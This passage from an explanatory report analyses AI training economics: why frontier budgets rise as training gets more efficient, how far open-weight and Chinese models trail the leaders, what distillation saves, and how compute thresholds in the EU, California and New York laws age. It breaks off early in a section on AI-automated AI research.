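| 10^17 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $90 million |

If the middle figure is right, a person learns with about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, a much smaller advantage than people have in the amount of text they need. If the highest is right, a person uses nearly as much compute as the 10^26 FLOP run, so human learning is no evidence that training could use much less. If the lowest is right, a single student could afford the final training run, given methods as good as the brain's.

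## Why do frontier budgets keep rising while training gets more efficient?

The cost of reaching a given ability can still fall a long way, yet the largest developers spend more every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, explains how both can happen. Better methods or chips let more developers afford an existing level of performance (the "access effect") and also give every developer better performance for the same money (the "performance effect").

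Their example of the access effect comes from image recognition. Training a program that correctly labelled 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that spending $1,000 in 2021 bought a better program than it had in 2017.

They then imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is always the first to train a model with a new ability. The smaller company does so later, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large company has trained a better model.

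The leading developers have increased their spending much faster than everyone else. They have also become more secretive, so their rivals don't get every improvement at once. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect both changes to widen the lead.

### Why developers spend the savings

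Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies typically end up spending more as training gets more efficient, because a more capable model is worth so much that they put all of the gains into training better ones. Leading developers regularly find these gains, which he calls compute multipliers. They are mostly small, about 1.2 times, but sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. Amodei was responding to investors, who reacted to DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run in January 2025 as if cheaper training meant that developers would need fewer chips.

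He gave an invented example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If efficiency doubles, a developer can get the 40% model for $5 million, or still spend $10 million and get a model that solves about 46%.

A little algebra shows when a developer should prefer the better model. Suppose each extra 20 percentage points earns the developer V dollars, before subtracting the cost of training. If the developer spends S dollars and its efficiency is e, its profit is

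V × log₁₀(e × S) − S

plus a constant. Profit is highest when S = V / ln 10, or about 0.43 × V. The efficiency e doesn't appear in the answer, so the best budget is the same however efficient training becomes.

If V is $1 billion, the developer should spend $434 million. When efficiency doubles, it could train the same model for half that and save $217 million. But spending that $217 million on more training would add 6 percentage points, worth $301 million, so the developer does better to keep its budget at $434 million.

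On these assumptions, efficiency alone doesn't explain why budgets rise. They rise when V does, for example because more people use AI. Amodei's stronger claim, that efficiency gains lead companies to spend more, holds only if each improvement is worth more than the one before. That is plausible for some jobs, since going from 90% of a task to all of it removes the need for a person to finish the work.

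Developers lose the incentive to raise budgets when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little reason to spend heavily on improving that accuracy. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. A leading developer that reaches one benefits little from further efficiency improvements, while smaller developers keep catching up.

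Amodei had an interest in the question, since he was arguing for tighter American controls on chip exports to China and his company was raising money to buy more chips. Developers also don't always do what he described. DeepSeek used most of V4-Flash's efficiency gain to make the model cheaper to run. But the prediction he gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, has held up fairly well. He said many companies would soon match DeepSeek's models cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, and Moonshot more than tripled the active parameters of its Kimi models within a year.

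### What happens over two years

Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train. Suppose also that each year, better methods cut the computing needed to match a given model by a factor of 3, a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing, and the budget for the leading run grows 2.4-fold. The cost of matching today's best model then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.35, or 4.05, each year. After two years, matching it costs $100 million ÷ 4.05², or about $6 million, while the leading run costs $100 million × 2.4², or $576 million.

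The leader benefits from the same improvements as everyone else, so its new run has about 94 times (5.76 × 16.4) the effective compute of the original. The table varies the assumptions, and its second row uses estimates from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which puts the gain from better methods, including post-training, at 4.5-fold a year.

| Methods, per year | Computing per dollar, per year | Top budget, per year | Cost to match the old model | Cost of the leading run | Leader's effective compute |
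|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.4 | $6.1 million | $576 million | 94 times |
| 4.5 | 1.35 | 2.6 | $2.7 million | $676 million | 249 times |
| 10 | 1.35 | 2.4 | $0.5 million | $576 million | 1,050 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | $11 million | $576 million | 52 times |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2 | $6.1 million | $400 million | 66 times |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1 | $6.1 million | $100 million | 16 times |

Faster progress in methods makes the old model cheaper to match, but it also widens the gap between the old model and the leader's new one. Even in the last row, where the leader's budget stays the same, its new run has 16 times the effective compute of the old one.

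A report from CNAS, a think tank in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion over a longer period. It estimates that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, close to the 4.05-fold in the example. The report forecasts that only a few companies will remain at the frontier, while the abilities they develop spread quickly to others.

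### When would a follower catch up?

A second developer that spends $10 million a run when the leader spends $100 million could match the leader's original model after about 20 months without increasing its budget. By then, the leader would be spending more than $400 million a run. After two years, the second developer would have a 58th of the leader's compute, down from a tenth.

If both developers use the same methods and pay the same prices, the ratio between them depends only on their budgets. The follower therefore catches up only if its budget grows faster than the leader's.

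| Leader's budget, per year | Follower's budget, per year | Time until they are equal | Cost of each run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 2.4 times | never | – |
| 2.4 times | 3 times | 10 years | about $840 billion |
| 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 3.3 years | $1.8 billion |
| unchanged | 2 times | 3.3 years | $100 million |

The second row is hardly possible, since $840 billion is nearly as much as all the future spending Anthropic has committed to. A follower can realistically catch up in this way only if it finds a very rich backer or the leader stops increasing its budget. Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, as developers ran short of money or chip factories.

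A gap in compute also overstates the gap in performance, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If a leader has Chinchilla's predicted loss and a follower has a tenth of its compute, the follower's loss is about 0.079 higher under the corrected Chinchilla law. If better methods work like extra compute and the follower's budget stays flat, the difference in loss after two years is about 0.073, even though the leader's compute has grown almost sixfold relative to the follower's. If the follower instead keeps a tenth of the leader's compute, the difference shrinks to 0.035.

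Customers may still notice small differences in loss. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code is only 0.15 higher than that of the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples of markets where the better model wins, however small its advantage.

Developers could also hold themselves back. Kaplan has said he is eager to work with other companies on shared measures for pacing AI development. A limit on loss, as Pachocki proposed, would in effect cap performance. The leaders would stop at the agreed level while the cost of reaching it kept falling for everyone else, so the limit would have to apply to the followers too.

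### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 looks like a counterexample to the idea that developers put efficiency gains into larger training runs. Before it, each new whole-numbered GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

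Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5. At $2 per H100 per hour, that would cost between $170 million and $790 million. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made post-training far more productive. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer using the older methods might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. It could match that overall performance with the newer methods by spending $20 million on pretraining and the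 same amount as before on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. But reinforcement learning, and the experiments needed to get it right, take longer on a large model. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality practice tasks. With Anthropic ahead in coding and people expecting GPT-5 since 2023, OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

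OpenAI saved money on the final training run for GPT-5 compared with GPT-4.5, but the saving was small next to the growth in its research budget. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. On the round numbers above, the final run's share of that year's spending fell from 4% to 0.2%. Once experiments are included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

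So GPT-5 is a counterexample to the claim that each saving pays for a larger training run, but it is consistent with the claim that developers keep spending on better models. Amodei's description of savings being "poured back" into training also doesn't literally explain where the money comes from. A saving of $180 million could not have paid for a $4 billion increase, and OpenAI lost more than $20 billion on its operations in 2025. Investors covered the difference because they expected better models to be worth the expense.

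Epoch AI thought the fall in training compute would be temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, starting from a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would have matched pretraining compute within eight months. After that, a developer could expand it further only by making the whole run bigger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI seems to have returned to larger runs in 2026, if gw's account is right, though Anthropic kept most of its runs that year below 10^26 FLOP.

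### The cost of entering the market

Economists have asked whether rising budgets will leave room for more than a few developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the costs of a general-purpose AI model into pretraining it, adapting it to particular uses, and running it for customers. Developers pay for pretraining once, while running the model costs relatively little per answer. The more customers a developer has, the less each one has to contribute to the cost of pretraining.

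Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 to run for every million tokens. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $3 per million. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $12, so it would lose money if it matched a price of $3 and customers if it charged enough to break even. The same model can also serve programmers, doctors and travel agents, so a developer can spread the development cost over many industries.

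A growing market doesn't necessarily support more developers. If every firm in an industry needs one factory of a standard size, a market twice as large can support about twice as many firms. But AI developers compete on quality, and the amount worth spending on quality grows with the market, as it did with V in the earlier example. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and staying at the frontier costs each one $15 billion a year. The market can then support four developers. If those earnings double while the cost rises 2.4-fold to $36 billion, it can support only three.

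Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or revenue would grow faster, but they noted that if past trends continued, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. That now looks very unlikely, because it would require a run 2,500 times as expensive as the most expensive one in Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. But company budgets are a better measure of what it costs to stay at the frontier, and they have grown much faster. At Anthropic, compute costs grew faster than revenue from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

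A new company also has to find chips and people. Nvidia supplied an estimated 98% of the graphics chips in data centres in early 2024. Skilled researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and experienced colleagues, so a new company usually has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. This makes a shortage of compute harder to overcome, because good engineers could make do with less.

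Several start-ups have stopped competing to build frontier models. In March 2024, Microsoft paid Inflection AI $650 million in a licensing deal and hired its founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of new models played an important part in all three.

Established developers can increasingly pay for the next model with revenue from the last one. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of its compute spending went on serving customers, which works out to less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. Much of the remaining revenue could go towards research.

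Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. Customers have therefore paid for most of what the company has spent, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A newcomer with no customers would have to raise the whole cost of a competing model from investors, who would know that Anthropic had $131 billion available to respond.

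### Evidence that the market is still open

A lead in AI can disappear quickly. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Little more than a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The revised paper describes fierce competition and treats concentration as a future risk.

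In November 2024, users preferred the top model on that leaderboard to the fourth-best only 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of using its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In such a market, nobody earns back the cost of training, and having more customers doesn't help much. Anthropic's accounts suggest that by 2026 this had changed for at least one of the leaders, but high margins also attract new competitors.

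xAI is the clearest case of successful entry. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three best models. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. That is a very small group, though, and xAI also had a close relationship with Musk's social network X, a source of training data that few newcomers could match.

Renting chips reduces the money an entrant needs at the start. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest includes capacity that other developers can rent. But the leaders' share is growing, and Epoch AI thinks it could become much larger within a few years. Renting can also quickly become expensive when the leaders are short of chips themselves, as the rise in H100 prices during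 2026 showed.

Open-weight models remove more of the fixed cost, because an entrant can download a pretrained model and pay only for post-training. Amodei thought that DeepSeek had probably made its reasoning model R1 very cheaply once it had V3, which anyone else could also start from. Free models also limit what other companies can charge for similar ones. But someone still has to pay for pretraining. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising, and in early 2023 it was too far behind to sell them. It could stop if either changed.

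Korinek and Vipra also see less reason for customers to choose the same company than there was with social networks, because a person gains almost nothing directly when someone else starts using the same chatbot. Habit still matters, and OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the market at the end of 2023. Extra data from users can improve a model, but it isn't the main source of better quality, and it helps the leader less if each additional conversation improves the model less.

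Competition from close followers gives leading developers another reason to raise their budgets. Epoch AI argues that a leader in this position can't keep its advantage for long with the same model, so it has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. Cheaper training helps followers catch up sooner, which leaves less time to charge a premium for a new model. If a leader responded by cutting its research budget, many other companies could soon offer an equivalent product for less.

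## Can developers with much less computing power keep up?

Many of the companies close behind the leaders have far less computing power. Most of them are Chinese and release open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely. Researchers therefore track two gaps that overlap heavily, one between open and closed models and one between Chinese and American models.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed models and scored 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

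For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the data, and counted the two models as level if the open one won at least 5% of these comparisons. This rule favours open models. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap would be six months.

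Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. Epoch AI used a different rule here, treating two models as equal if they were within one point of each other, so the seven-month and four-month figures are not directly comparable.

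*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Lags measured at launch, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, are therefore lower than averages taken over every day, such as Epoch AI's.

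### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers choose which test results to publish, and the ones DeepSeek chose put V4-Pro about level with closed models that were two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, put the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers can't see. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The table compares both open models with GPT-5.5.

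| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | no | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | partly | 46% | – | 79% |

The open models are close to GPT-5.5 on the public tests and far behind on the others. Their developers may have aimed training at well-known tests, or the public tests may have become too easy. When every strong model scores over 90%, their scores can't differ by much.

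The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models*, whose contributors include Håvard Tveit Ihle, creator of the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private benchmarks more systematically. For each of 17 benchmarks, it measures how long after a closed model first reaches a given score an open model does the same. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

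Two problems may exaggerate that difference. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its models. But CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own cloud servers, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found an eight-month gap.

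The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed on hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

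These figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched, so they don't show how long open models will take to match today's best. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen, and that in July Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models.

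Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. The gap between the leaders' and followers' best internal models could therefore be months longer than the gap between their products, unless followers wait as long before release.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

In April 2026, Anson Ho asked in an essay for Epoch AI whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete. Such a developer could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or learn from their models. Each route helps close the gap only if it benefits the follower more than the leaders, because equal gains would leave the tenfold difference in place.

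A shortage of chips encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that stores much less data for each token, and a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. A small developer may also take more risks, since a failed run costs it less. But testing new ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas save more compute in larger runs. The leaders also pay more and can hire researchers away from their rivals. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, produced the Transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Ho therefore expects the leaders to invent faster, if anything.

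Developers with less computing power have had more success copying advances. Knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs or talk to each other, and rivals can learn where to look just from hearing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

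DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case among language models. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and R1 matched it on several tests 130 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much, but the o1 figure is little more than a guess. R1 also scored 12 points lower than o1 on a set of tests chosen by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

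Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. Even a developer that learned the leader's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The leaders can copy too, since they read DeepSeek's published papers and can use its ideas with more chips.

Nathan Lambert's newsletter article *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) describes a form of copying that does favour followers. Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, such as a simulated computer with tasks to complete. Leading American developers pay enormous sums for new ones, Lambert writes, and followers later buy them at a steep discount, so the leaders in effect cover most of the cost of developing their rivals' training material. Lambert thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook this.

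### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the strict form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Sellers of closed models rarely reveal all those probabilities, so a rival usually has to train on the generated text alone.

The rival first collects questions of the kind it wants its model to handle. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the intermediate steps if it can see them. It discards wrong answers where a computer can check them, then trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pretraining. Because the examples already contain a good line of reasoning, the student doesn't have to find one through thousands of failed attempts.

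This stage is very cheap. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on them once takes about

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

or roughly $1,100 at the prices in the earlier worked example. Having R1 write the text would take less than half as much compute again.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows their scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and GPQA Diamond. The compute figures are estimates from the 6 × N × D rule, based on the assumption that Alibaba trained each model on about 18 trillion tokens before distillation.

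| Model | Compute before distillation (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 4.0 × 10^24 (full training) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Pretraining the largest student took almost as much compute as all of R1's training, so a developer starting from nothing would have saved very little by copying R1 this way. The final stage takes little compute, but it requires a good student and a good teacher that have already been trained.

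Distillation looks better when the students are compared with ordinary models of the same size. To match the students' scores without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. Ho distrusts figures that vary so much between tests, so he looks for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. From this evidence, he guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of abilities by several times, but not by ten times.

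Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the models distilled from R1 needed. Lambert thinks that could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot too, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor results on hacking tests support his accusation. This evidence is thin because a model could do badly on those tests for many other reasons.

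A leading developer can limit distillation by selling its best model only to selected customers. Distillation also doesn't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that a model generally needs to act reliably in varied environments. A follower has to build the systems for that training and pay for the compute itself.

Taking the three routes together, Ho concludes that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. Distillation narrows the gap several-fold, but the other two routes don't clearly favour the follower. He admits the evidence is limited, and he doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

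### Why hasn't the gap grown?

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute closed developers have for training and research. He attributes this to open developers having abundant talent, enough compute, and a slightly stronger focus on benchmarks. He thinks distillation helps them, but that a crackdown on it would not decide whether they keep up.

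A steady gap is less surprising if the followers' compute has grown about as fast as the leaders'. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower always has 1/r as much. The follower then reaches the leader's current level after

ln r / ln g years

This lag stays the same as long as r and g do. In the earlier two-year example, g was about 9.7 if better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, and about 32 if they cut it tenfold.

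| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag if g = 9.7 | Lag if g = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 6 months | 4 months |
| A tenth | 12 months | 8 months |
| A thirtieth | 18 months | 12 months |

Most of the measured gaps are between four and eight months. At the slower rate, a follower with a tenth of the compute must have made up a factor of about 2 to 5 by other means, which fits Ho's guess about distillation. The faster rate alone would explain a lag of eight months. The calculation ignores differences in how well companies use their compute, but it shows that a developer with far less compute can be only months behind.

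Ho offers much the same explanation. The best Chinese and open models have fallen further behind the frontier in training compute, but not dramatically, and he guesses that the gap in total compute has changed little.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap opens and closes in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and catch up. The researchers divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own set of tests, and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model of each era.

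| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The catch-up time halves in each era, but three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests for the agent era, and open models needed six months to match it. Llama 3.1 scored well above GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an open model outside the comparison may have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but SemiAnalysis staff prefer Fable for daily work.

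The cycles help explain why studies disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. R1 came out soon after the first reasoning model, so the gap was unusually small in January 2025, and a study that starts then finds that it grew. A study that starts at the beginning of an era finds that it shrank.

Lambert expects the leaders to pull ahead, despite the evidence so far. Millions of people use their products to do real jobs, which gives them training material that followers can't easily buy. The leaders are also moving into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where less data is public than in programming. He expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding problems as early as late 2026, and the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later.

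Access to chips may matter just as much. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. Export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production lags behind. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. In November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would be close to the average since 2023.

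Developers with less computing power may not need to match the best model to find customers. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a similarly capable American model, and found V4-Pro cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks. Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, where cost matters more than small gains in ability.

### Laws that rely on expensive training

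Several governments use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that New York's legislature first passed covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million, or more than $5 million for a model distilled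 from a frontier model.

At the prices in the worked example, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $14 million and one at the US threshold about $139 million. The table applies both thresholds to Epoch AI's compute estimates and ECI scores. Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
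| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | no | no |

Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4 and slightly ahead of Grok 4, but its training compute falls below both thresholds. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in the table, falls below the American one. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also fall below it, according to Kaplan's disclosure that December. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP can be matched with 10^25 about two years later, or one year later if the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

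A threshold in dollars becomes outdated even faster than one in compute, because chips get cheaper as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier two-year example, $100 million buys about four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Distillation avoids both kinds of threshold. The student's compute total excludes the teacher's training, and the final stage of copying R1 costs thousands of times less than New York's original $5 million limit.

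Regulators could lower the thresholds as training improves. The EU's law lets the Commission adjust its threshold for better algorithms and hardware, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that fell by two-thirds each year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. It would then cover training runs costing about $5 million at today's prices, including many by small companies whose models do nothing new.

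Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that a law could apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. It would cover a company like Anthropic however efficiently it trained each model. California already does this in part with a revenue test, but such a test can miss a capable follower. Zhipu AI, which released what was probably the best open-weight model of its time in June 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace it would pass California's $500 million threshold in 2028.

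Laws could also depend on what a model can do. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its test results or number of users. Pachocki's proposed limit on loss and Kaplan's proposed shared capability measures also rely on model performance. Regulators would then have to agree on which tests to use, and different tests can give different results. DeepSeek V4-Pro looked two months behind the frontier on one set and eight months behind on another. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models to test, not to determine what a developer must do.

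A filter that catches only the leading developers would still give some warning. UK AISI treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. The lag is four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. Lambert thinks a national ban on powerful open models would be hard to enforce after that, because training one close to the frontier costs little compared with deploying AI on a large scale, and some other country would eventually pay for it.

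## Will AI systems that do AI research find large gains without more chips?

Better training methods have so far come mostly from skilled people, who are scarce even at companies with plenty of chips. If AI systems could do the research, a developer could run thousands of copies of them on chips it already owns. Each improvement would make the copies more capable or reduce the compute they need, so they would find the next one sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The systems' abilities would then rise sharply even without more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

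*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario with a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers. Some experts think these AIs would soon make several years of progress in one year. Others agree that progress would speed up but expect something to block the feedback loop of AIs improving AI.

### When the feedback sustains itself

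Much of the disagreement is about how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The usual models express this with a single number, the returns to research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

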